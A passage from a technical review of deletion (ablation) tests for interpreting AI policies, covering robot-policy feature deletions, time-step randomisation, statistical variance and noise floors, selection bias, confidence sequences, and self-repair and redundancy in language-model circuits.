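| Part of the policy | No deletion | Event-aligned | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
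| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, the most active features were not the most influential. Deleting a feature that was active throughout caused an average drop of 4.5 points, compared with 19.2 for an event-aligned feature. The two rankings shared only 5% of their top features. In π0.5's action expert, however, deleting the most active features did at least as much damage as deleting the event-aligned ones, and more at layer 17.

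The success rates for the action expert are also hard to interpret because most are at or near zero. If deleting either of two features makes every run fail, the rates can't show which feature matters more. The backbone has the opposite problem, since no single deletion there had much effect. But deleting 16 random features at once from its first layer reduced success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%.

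To check whether the size of the change explained the damage, Jin and colleagues reduced one feature to 60% of its activity and compared the result with equally large changes in other directions. At layer 17 of the action expert, reducing the feature lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%, while changing a direction picked from 64 random ones lowered it to 89.0%. Nearly half of the drop may therefore come from the size of the disturbance. In OpenVLA, none of these partial changes had a measurable effect, so there is no matched control for the full deletions that lowered success by 19.2 points. Size is still an unlikely explanation there, because deleting the more active features did less harm even though it probably disturbed the layer more.

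#### Changes that the success rate misses

Deleting a feature throughout a run gives its effects time to accumulate. Jin and colleagues tested this at layer 17 of the action expert, on 12 tasks with 15 starting positions each, all of which the intact policy had completed:

| Feature deleted | Success |
|---|---|
| For the last 10 steps before the intact policy finished | 83.9% |
| For the last 30 steps before the intact policy finished | 71.1% |
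| For 30 earlier steps, when the feature was most active | 58.3% |
| For the whole run | 16.7% |

A longer deletion also covers more of the moments when the robot needs the feature, so accumulation isn't the only possible explanation for the last row.

Behaviour can also change in ways that the success rate doesn't measure. In OpenVLA runs that succeeded both with and without the deletion, deleting an event-aligned feature shifted the gripper's path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for a random feature.

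Measuring the movement itself gives a more detailed result. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of a deletion and fixed a feature at a high value throughout a run. They then measured the share of steps on which the arm moved in the direction they had named the feature after. In OpenVLA, the share rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In π0.5, fixing a feature named for movement in one direction lowered the share from 0.36 to 0.06, so the feature affected that movement, but in the opposite way to what its name implied.

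Even when deleting a feature makes every run fail, the test doesn't show what the feature does. Jin and colleagues deleted one feature of π0.5 while the robot was putting a bowl on a stove. The bowl's maximum height fell by 14 cm and all 30 runs failed. Two other tests didn't support the interpretation that the feature controls lifting. Halving its activity changed the height by only about half a centimetre, and 29 of 30 runs succeeded. Increasing its activity when the robot had an unrelated instruction didn't make the robot lift the bowl higher.

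The event-aligned features weren't specific to their tasks either. Deleting a feature from OpenVLA reduced success by 17.8 points on the task used to select it and 17.3 points on a different task. Jin and colleagues conclude that deletions can change behaviour but "do not establish that the feature alone produces its assigned behavior".

### Deleting time steps

Some explanations name the moments that decided a game instead of the component behind an action. To test them, researchers delete the policy's decisions at those moments. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues proposed this procedure:

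1. Take a recorded game and the $K$ steps that the explanation ranks as most important.
2. Find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that stretch.
4. Take random actions until the stretch ends.
5. Let the policy finish the game, and measure how much the final reward has changed.

If the stretch lasts $l$ of the game's $T$ steps and the reward changes by $d$, the score is

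$$F = \log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. A low score is good, because it means that a few steps made a large difference. In a game of 200 steps, a 10-step stretch that turns a win into a loss scores $\log 0.05$, or −3.0, while a 40-step stretch with the same effect scores −1.6. If the result doesn't change at all, the score is infinite, so a tester needs a rule for such games. The procedure also ignores important steps outside the longest stretch, and Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest testing several stretches as an improvement.

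StateMask trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping the total reward close to the original. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. Across ten games, the reward changed by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. In their later survey, Cheng and colleagues describe removing the unimportant parts as the dual of the usual deletion test.

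The effect depends heavily on which steps are randomised. When StateMask chose 10% of the steps in Pong for random actions, the agent's win rate fell by 84.9 points. It fell by only 0.4 points when the steps with the highest estimated future reward were randomised instead, perhaps because that estimate is highest when the agent has already won the point. The comparison favours StateMask, since it learns which steps matter by randomising actions and observing the reward. It can also miss important steps whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out.

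A random action replaces the output of the whole policy, whichever component produced it. Deleting time steps can therefore support the claim that the game depended on a particular moment, but it can't show whether the agent moved because of the ball or because of its opponent's paddle. Pravetz's test of the Go policy, which played a random move whenever a given concept came up, has the same limitation, because the concept determined only which steps to randomise.

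The two tests work well together. In Pong, a tester could first use random actions to find the steps at which the agent's movement decides the point, and then delete the ball or the opponent's paddle from the screen only at those steps.

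## How much the result varies

A deletion test usually ends in an average, such as a mean change of 0.30 m/s² over 1,000 states. Anyone who repeats the test will get a somewhat different average, for up to six reasons:

| Source of variation | What differs in a repeat | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| States | The policy faces other moments | Effects in many states |
| Episodes | The runs start differently or go differently | Averages of separate runs |
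| Training seeds | Training again gives a policy with other weights | Several trained policies |
| Refits of the explanation | Fitting again gives other components | Several fits to one policy |
| Random replacements | The deleted component gets another borrowed or random value | Several replacements per state |
| Sampled actions | The policy draws another action at random | Several draws per state |

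Not every test has all six sources of variation. The speed controller always gives the same action in the same state, and its rules are part of the policy, so only the first three remain when the replacement is zero. The third matters only if the claim is about a way of training controllers rather than one particular controller.

### Spread and precision

Suppose a deletion changes the acceleration by 2.0 m/s² in 10% of states and by 0.02 m/s² in the other 90%. The mean effect is 0.22 m/s², the standard deviation is 0.59 m/s² and the median is 0.02 m/s². No state has an effect close to the mean. The component matters a great deal in a few situations and hardly at all in the rest. This spread is a property of the policy, so more data won't remove it.

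The standard error measures how precisely the tester knows the mean. For $N$ independent states, it is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so it falls from 0.027 with 500 states to 0.003 with 50,000, while the standard deviation stays at 0.59. Papers often print "±" without labeling it as a standard deviation or a standard error. For an effect this uneven, the share of states in which the action changes by more than, say, 0.5 m/s² is more informative than either.

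Effects inside real networks vary this much. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by giving each connection the value it would have had under an altered prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they approximated the effects with a gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise.

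Some of the apparent spread can come from how the score is calculated. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) kept only some of a language model's connections active and divided the resulting change in behaviour by the full model's behaviour. This error score is 0 when the reduced and full models behave the same. For one prompt, it was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 when they kept more. The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero, where the actual gap between the two models' outputs tended to be small.

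A relative deletion effect, which divides the change in the action by the size of the original action, can be very large when the original action is close to zero. If the car accelerates at 0.001 m/s² and a deletion changes this by 0.02 m/s², the relative change is 2,000%, although a passenger would not notice it. One such state can dominate an average across states. Dividing the average change by the average size of the action is safer than averaging the ratios.

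Wu and colleagues also found that the model used different parts for the same grammatical task depending on the sentence template. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose important connections hardly overlapped. An average over both groups would describe neither, so it makes sense to examine different kinds of state, such as motorway and city driving, separately before averaging over them.

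### States from the same episode

The formula for the standard error assumes independent states, but consecutive states in one drive are nearly identical. Suppose a tester records 20 episodes of 100 states each. In every state, the tester deletes the most active component and then a random one, and takes the difference between the two effects. On average, deleting the most active component changes the action by 0.08 m/s² more than deleting a random one, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.50 m/s².

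Treating the 2,000 states as independent gives a standard error of $0.50/\sqrt{2000}$ = 0.011 and a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.10, which looks conclusive. Now suppose that two differences from the same episode have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.2. With $n$ states per episode, the variance of the mean is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (n - 1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.2 = 20.8.$$

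The 2,000 states carry about as much information as 2,000 / 20.8 = 96 independent ones. The standard error is therefore $0.50/\sqrt{96}$ = 0.051, more than four times the 0.011 it would be if all 2,000 were independent. With 20 episodes, the 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors on each side of the estimate (t distribution, 19 degrees of freedom), from −0.03 to 0.19. This interval includes zero, so the test has not shown that removing the most active component changes the action more than removing a random one.

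The tester can get the correct standard error without knowing $\rho$ by averaging the differences within each episode and applying the ordinary formula to the 20 averages. A bootstrap, which recomputes the mean on many random resamples of the data, also works if it resamples whole episodes.

Repeated overrides in a single state can also be mistaken for independent trials. Pravetz counted five overrides in each of 500 Go positions as 2,500 trials, which gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the reported spread across positions implies 1.4.

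### Whether to add seeds, episodes or states

The variance of the overall mean splits into one part for each level of the data. Let $P$ be the number of policies trained with different seeds, $E$ the number of episodes per policy and $n$ the number of states per episode. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PE} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{PEn},$$

where $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the variances between policies, between episodes of one policy and between states of one episode. In the example, a correlation of 0.2 means that a fifth of the total variance of 0.25 lies between episodes, so $\sigma_E^2$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_S^2$ is 0.20. For one given policy, the variance of the mean is 0.05/20 + 0.20/2000 = 0.0026, which again gives a standard error of 0.051.

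Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so more states from the same 20 episodes would barely help. Using every tenth state, or 200 instead of 2,000, would raise the standard error only to 0.059.

If the claim is about the training method, the variation between policies counts too. Suppose $\sigma_P$ is 0.05. Here are three ways to use ten times as many states:

| Policies | Episodes per policy | States per episode | Standard error |
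|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.023 |

The tester should therefore add episodes first if the claim is about one existing policy, and seeds first if it is about a way of training. Training ten policies takes far more compute than recording 200 episodes, which is presumably why so many papers use a single policy. But $\sigma_P$ cannot be estimated from a single policy, so a tester who had only one could not have computed the first three standard errors in the table.

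Changing the training seed can even reverse the sign of a result. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a language model that writes out its reasoning and then decides whether to speak or stay silent at each point in a group conversation. They counted how often the decision changed when they removed the second half of the reasoning, and how often it changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler. Their measure is how much more often the decision changed with the filler than with the removal, which should be positive if the content of the reasoning matters.

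Mendi and Bent trained the model three times with the same reward and different seeds. The measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each value was significant in a test on the individual decisions (p ≤ 0.02). Anyone with only the second run would have reported the opposite of the third. With each run as one data point, the mean is 0.029 and the 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.26. Mendi and Bent conclude, surely correctly, that comparisons between rewards should count training runs rather than individual decisions.

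Leaving out failed runs makes the variation look smaller. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, computed deletion curves for four kinds of network, each trained with three seeds, on maps of defects in silicon wafers. One seed gave one of the networks a degenerate start, so they replaced it with another. They disclose this, and it is reasonable for a study of working classifiers, but the reported spread applies only to training runs that succeed.

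Refitting the explanation adds another term to the formula, but a mean is a poor summary when each fit selects different components. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search for important connections each time. They compared the selected sets by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either set. The index averaged 0.56, so two sets of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a result stable.

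New prompts gave a higher average, 0.79, than resampling did. This is odd, because two new samples should differ at least as much as two resamples of the same data. Perhaps the datasets differed in size. In any case, the resampling figure may make the method look less stable than it is.

### The noise floor

Some policies draw their actions at random, and then the action changes even when the tester deletes nothing. Suppose the acceleration in a given state follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two independent draws $a$ and $a'$ has mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2$, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. So

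$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert a - a' \rvert = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.2 m/s², the average distance is 0.23 m/s², which is the noise floor. A tester who measures a mean distance of 0.24 m/s² after a deletion has found almost no effect. Averaging over more states makes the estimate more precise but doesn't lower the noise floor, because distances can't be negative and so never cancel.

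Two actions sampled from a policy can differ even when nothing is deleted, and the average distance between them grows with the number of action dimensions. For a robot action made of seven numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average Euclidean distance between two samples is 0.72. If a policy with discrete actions brakes with probability 0.6 and otherwise accelerates, two independent samples differ 48% of the time.

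The best way to keep sampling noise out of the measurement is to use the same random numbers before and after the deletion. If the policy computes its action as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, using the same $\varepsilon$ in both runs means the actions differ only if the deletion changed $\mu$ or $\sigma$. Comparing only the means also removes the noise, but it misses deletions that make the policy more erratic without changing its average action. For discrete actions, total variation avoids sampling noise by comparing the action probabilities directly.

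Shared random numbers help less in closed loop, because the same number may no longer have the same effect after the two runs reach different states. Giving the simulator and the policy separate streams of random numbers also helps, because an extra draw by one then doesn't shift all the later draws of the other.

A tester who can't control the random numbers can estimate the floor by running the intact policy twice, then subtract it from the measured change. Subtracting average distances can badly underestimate the shift, though. With $\sigma$ = 0.2, a deletion that shifts the mean action by 0.10 raises the average distance from 0.226 to only 0.240, a difference of 0.014. Squared distances work better because the expected squared distance is exactly the squared shift plus $2\sigma^2$. Here it is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, so subtracting 0.08 and taking the square root gives 0.10. The difference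 may be negative by chance in a single state, so the tester should average over states before taking the root instead of setting negative values to zero.

#### A floor from retraining

Training is also random, so a test that retrains or fine-tunes the policy after a deletion has a much higher noise floor. *Who Taught the Robot That?*, the study of removing one user's corrections, shows how to estimate that floor. The target was the policy that would exist without that user, which the researchers could compute in simulation by rerunning everything. They retrained the target with three new seeds and measured the average distance between these copies and the original target. No removal method can be expected to get closer to the target than that average distance.

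In a simulated delivery task, they reported distances as multiples of the floor:

| Removal method | How users corrected the robot | Distance ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the other users' training sessions in order | Took over control | 0.91 |
| Retrain on all the other users' data at once | Took over control | 1.30 |
| Repeat the other users' training sessions in order | Nudged the robot's action | 1.50 |

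The first method came as close to the target as could be measured. An equivalence test found its distance from the target equal to the measurement floor within ±0.25 (p = 0.001). This test suits the claim because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. All comparisons used matched seeds, usually 20.

The discrepancy is also larger than a ratio of 1.30 suggests. If squared distances add as in the example above, the systematic part is about $\sqrt{1.30^2 - 1} = 0.83$ floors, almost as large as the training noise.

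The floor has to include only the sources of variation present in the comparison. Repeating the sessions in order leaves everything before the removed user's first session unchanged, so those rows use a lower floor, measured by retraining only the later part. An ordinary deletion in a fixed policy involves no retraining, so a floor measured with new training seeds would be far too high for it.

### Selecting the largest effect

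Suppose a network has 100 components, each with a true mean effect of 0.30, and the tester measures each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 100 measurements will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 0.43. The tester then reports a component that stands out from the rest, although all 100 have the same true mean effect.

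This selection bias arises only when the tester chooses the component by its measured effect. Choosing the component by its activity and then measuring its effect once avoids the bias. In practice the errors are also partly shared, because the tester measures all the components in the same states. Shared errors raise or lower all the effects together, so they don't favour any one component.

Testing the chosen component in new states, the remedy for a circular choice, also removes this bias. In the example, the component's expected effect in new states is 0.30. These states should come from whole new episodes, because a state recorded a tenth of a second after one used for selection is nearly the same state. Jia, Zhao and Li took a similar precaution. They put all the wafers from a production lot in the same training, validation or test set, because wafers from the same lot tend to have similar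 defects.

Trying several layers, replacement values or distance measures and reporting the best result has the same effect as selecting among components, so the tester should choose these before looking at the held-out episodes. For one of their analyses, for example, Mendi and Bent chose the layer on one set of data and scored it on another.

If there is too little data to hold any out, the tester can widen the intervals. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components, so 100 components need 99.95% intervals instead of 95% ones, which means extending each interval 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of 2.0. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that statisticians could develop such methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

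### Checking the result while the test runs

The intervals so far assume that the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which produces too many false findings with ordinary 95% intervals. If the most active component is no better than its control and the tester makes ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is about 19%.

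Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every sample, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true mean is at least 95%. The tester can therefore check as often as desired and stop at any point. In the simplest version, with $\hat{\theta}_n$ for the average of the first $n$ scores and $\theta$ for the true mean, the interval after $n$ samples is

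$$\lvert \hat{\theta}_n - \theta \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Each interval misses the true value with probability at most $\delta_n$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, which is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. After 2,000 samples, the interval extends 0.070 on each side. If the tester had fixed the sample size at 2,000 beforehand, the same type of bound would give 0.030, so being able to check at any time more than doubles the width.

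The first version ignores how much the scores vary. The second uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below a candidate mean. If the candidate is the true mean, no strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every candidate against which the gambler has reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly against wrong candidates, so the interval is narrow.

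In the main experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. Asiaee ran the model on altered sentences, restored a few of its attention heads (units that move information between words) to their original values, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. Restoring heads is the reverse of deleting them, but the statistics are the same. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average. Confirming that the true mean was at least 90% took 1,875 samples with the simple version and 102 with the betting version. Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 30. In 500 repeated runs per setting, the betting intervals contained the true value 93.0% to 100% of the time, always at least as often as the chosen confidence level required.

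The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **The score lies between 0 and 1.** An acceleration difference meets this condition after division by its largest possible value.
- **The inputs are independent draws from a stated population.** Consecutive states of a run are not. The tester can use one average per episode instead, but 20 episodes are then far too few, because the simple interval would extend 0.50 on each side. Even when Asiaee compared a network with itself, confirming 90% agreement took 64 samples with betting.
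- **The interventions come from a stated distribution.** The answer can depend heavily on it. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped internal values between images and checked whether a reduced version of the network, with half the units of one layer, still gave the same answers. The two agreed in 99.0% of cases when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

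The method also lets the tester concentrate on interventions that seem likely to reveal failures, and reweights the scores so that the estimate still applies to the stated distribution. The evidence for this feature is weaker. In a comparison with five seeds per method, ordinary random sampling needed the fewest samples at the median, both to reject a poor reduction (88, against 118 for the better of the two targeted methods) and to confirm a good one (1,217 against 1,708).

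Certification doesn't cover the choice of score. Asiaee acknowledges that if the score is badly chosen, even a precise interval describes the wrong quantity.

### Whether deletion scores rank explanations consistently

Researchers had already raised concerns about these statistics in work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied methods that psychologists use to check whether different raters give the same people similar scores. They treated each image as a rater that ranks several explanation methods. They scored four methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network, on 10,000 small photographs. One of the scores was the pixel-flipping measure of Samek and colleagues.

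The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked in a similar place for most images. The confidence intervals for the mean scores were still very narrow because there were so many images, so a tester could be almost certain which method was best on average but have little idea which was best for the next image.

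One method may really explain pictures of frogs better and another pictures of ships, so low agreement between rankings doesn't prove that the score is bad. Stronger evidence is that two versions of the score gave conflicting rankings. Deleting the most relevant pixels first put a gradient-based method or SHAP at the top, depending on the replacement value. Deleting the least relevant pixels first, where a slow fall in the network's output is good, reversed the order and put the edge detector among the best. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they say their results show that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

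Later reviews have sometimes dropped that caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the study for the claim that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Its advice to use several different metrics and report where they disagree is still sensible. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of the reliability checks to other metrics and points out that a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

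*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics that remove or add pixels step by step ranked explanation methods similarly, while metrics designed to correct the flaws of such tests gave noticeably different rankings. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, reports correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness metric and several others, but two of its metrics were unrelated to the rest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two accepted definitions of faithfulness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

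Agreement between two deletion scores is weak support for an explanation, because the scores come from the same procedure and probably share its errors. Running more episodes and seeds would make both scores more precise but no more independent of each other.

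## What a small change does not show

A deletion can barely move the action even though the component drives it, most simply because another component supports the same action.

Suppose the speed controller's three rules have activities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and recommend −2, −2 and +1 m/s². The activities always sum to 1, so the tester renormalises the remaining ones after each deletion. These are the actions for every set of rules the tester could keep:

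| Rules kept | Action (m/s²) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1.7 | |
| 2 and 3 | −1.4 | +0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.5 | +0.20 |
| 1 and 2 | −2.0 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +2.70 |

When the car is braking hard, deleting braking rule 1 changes the action by 0.30 and deleting braking rule 2 changes it by 0.20. Deleting both changes it by 2.70, and the car speeds up instead of braking. A tester who deleted only one rule at a time would think that neither rule mattered much.

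Renormalising hides the effect of rule 1 here because rule 2 recommends the same action, and its weight doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 when rule 1 is deleted. If the tester instead sets a deleted rule's contribution to zero and leaves the other weights alone, deleting rule 1 changes the action by 1.00, deleting rule 2 changes it by 0.80, and deleting both changes it by 1.80, so neither rule's effect is hidden.

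### Limits, margins and cancellation

Deleting a cause can also leave the action unchanged when the output is at its limit. Suppose that two rules contribute −9 and −8 m/s² in an emergency, but the brakes can deliver only 8. If the tester deletes either rule, the car still brakes at 8 m/s². Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a more gradual version inside networks, where a unit's response flattens out as its input grows. If two components each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, its output is 0.9997. Deleting one lowers the output to 0.982, and deleting both lowers it to 0.5. Measuring the value before it is limited or flattened, as well as the output, usually reveals the effect of a single deletion.

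A discrete choice with a wide margin can also hide a component's contribution. If a policy scores braking at 10 and accelerating at 4, removing a component that supplies 5 of the 10 points can leave the choice unchanged. The loss still shows in the scores, because the margin falls from 6 to 1.

A later component can also partly cancel an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the case of an early component that adds $x$ to an output's score and a later one that reads the early one and subtracts $0.7x$. Deleting the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. That is the correct total effect, but it understates the early component's direct contribution, which is $x$.

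### Later parts of a network that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case of compensation. While a language model with 7 billion parameters completed factual statements, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then raised the score of the original answer more than it had before. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

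McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show why a null result is ambiguous. In both, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component and normally equals the input $u$. If $f = -x$, the output is 0 with or without $x$. If $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is deleted, the output is $u$ either way. So the deletion effect is zero both for a component whose influence is always cancelled and for one that normally produces the whole output.

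Rushing and Nanda found that several families of language models compensate when a single attention head is deleted. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation alone, which doesn't require any other part of the network to take over. These networks divide their activations by a measure of the activations' overall size before computing the output. Deleting a head tends to reduce that size, so the remaining activations are amplified, much as rule 2's weight doubled in the controller.

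More recent work suggests that some of the compensating parts were already active before the deletion. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is deleted. When the researchers removed the earlier layer's contribution, the reversal weakened, and some layers supported that contribution instead of reversing it.

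Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the stronger claim that self-repair is nothing more than this kind of standing opposition. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and varied the signal in one or two key neurons by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the intact signal, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed one. The support $E$ that a later component gave to the right answer roughly followed a straight line,

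$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $c$ is the component's support when the signal is absent. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component's support rises as the signal fades. The components they highlight opposed the right answer in the intact model, and this opposition shrank as they withdrew the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

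This is good evidence against a reserve that switches on at some threshold, at least in this task. I wouldn't generalise from it to all self-repair, because it comes from a single task and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

### Causes that make no difference

A deletion test applies philosophers' but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, but he accepted that something can be a cause without passing the test.

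In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, this is preemption. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, so the test wrongly implies that her rock was not a cause. In the controller, rules 1 and 2 overdetermine the decision to brake, while a backup that acts only after a deletion resembles Billy's late rock.

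Mueller argues that methods based on single deletions will systematically miss causes. He says that in preemption they would still find the first cause and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because if it takes over completely, deleting the first cause changes nothing either.

He adds that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of events. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a component can trigger an important intermediate step without making a difference to the final action.

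One reply is that networks are continuous, so deleting even a redundant component usually has some effect, such as the 0.30 for rule 1. Mueller answers that researchers then discard effects below a threshold. But he concedes that effects in networks often simply add, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that an unchanged output may not rule out a role for the deleted part, but treats this as a practical difficulty, common to every science that studies causes, which good controls can reduce. I think this is right, because a tester can set any value inside a network and rerun it as often as needed.

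Other definitions of cause suggest which tests to run. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a definition by Joseph Halpern, who developed the approach with Judea Pearl. Under this definition, we can hold some other facts as they actually were while we remove the candidate cause. Billy's late rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed doesn't help when both rocks hit at once, and in that case the two throws together count as the cause.

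*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) instead removes the preempted backups before removing the cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes another approach, which it attributes to Sander Beckers, in which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set that is enough for the outcome. Rule 1 qualifies because rules 1 and 3 together make the car brake, but rule 3 alone makes it accelerate.

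### Deleting components together

The most direct follow-up is to delete the named component along with others that might serve the same function. Testing one such group takes one extra run per state. Without a candidate group, the search requires many runs, because even 20 components have more than a million subsets.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much single deletions can miss. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of that prediction. Deleting all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads nearly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting the three heads and the eight backups together had 1.9 times the effect of their individual deletions added up.

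Deleting more components doesn't always have a larger effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that, on the same kind of sentence, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads did less damage than replacing those of the 26 heads in the known circuit (3.68 against about 4.7). Joint deletion can therefore miss a cause when the group also contains components that oppose it.

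#### Pairwise interaction

To find out which components cover for each other, the tester compares the effect of deleting both with the sum of the separate effects. With $\Delta$ for the signed change in the action,

$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = 2.70 - 0.30 - 0.20 = 2.20.$$

A value of zero would mean that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Here the single deletions miss nearly all of the joint effect. For 100 components, testing every pair takes 4,950 runs per state on top of the 100 single deletions. Testing only the pairs that include the named component takes 99.

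Gong and colleagues use a similar shortcut, ranking candidates by how much the effect of deleting them grows when the main components are removed. In the controller, deleting rule 2 changes the action by 0.20 when rule 1 is present and by 2.40 when rule 1 is removed.

In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Deleting other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups. In twelve further tests, however, the ranking agreed only weakly with how much each head compensated (0.12 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

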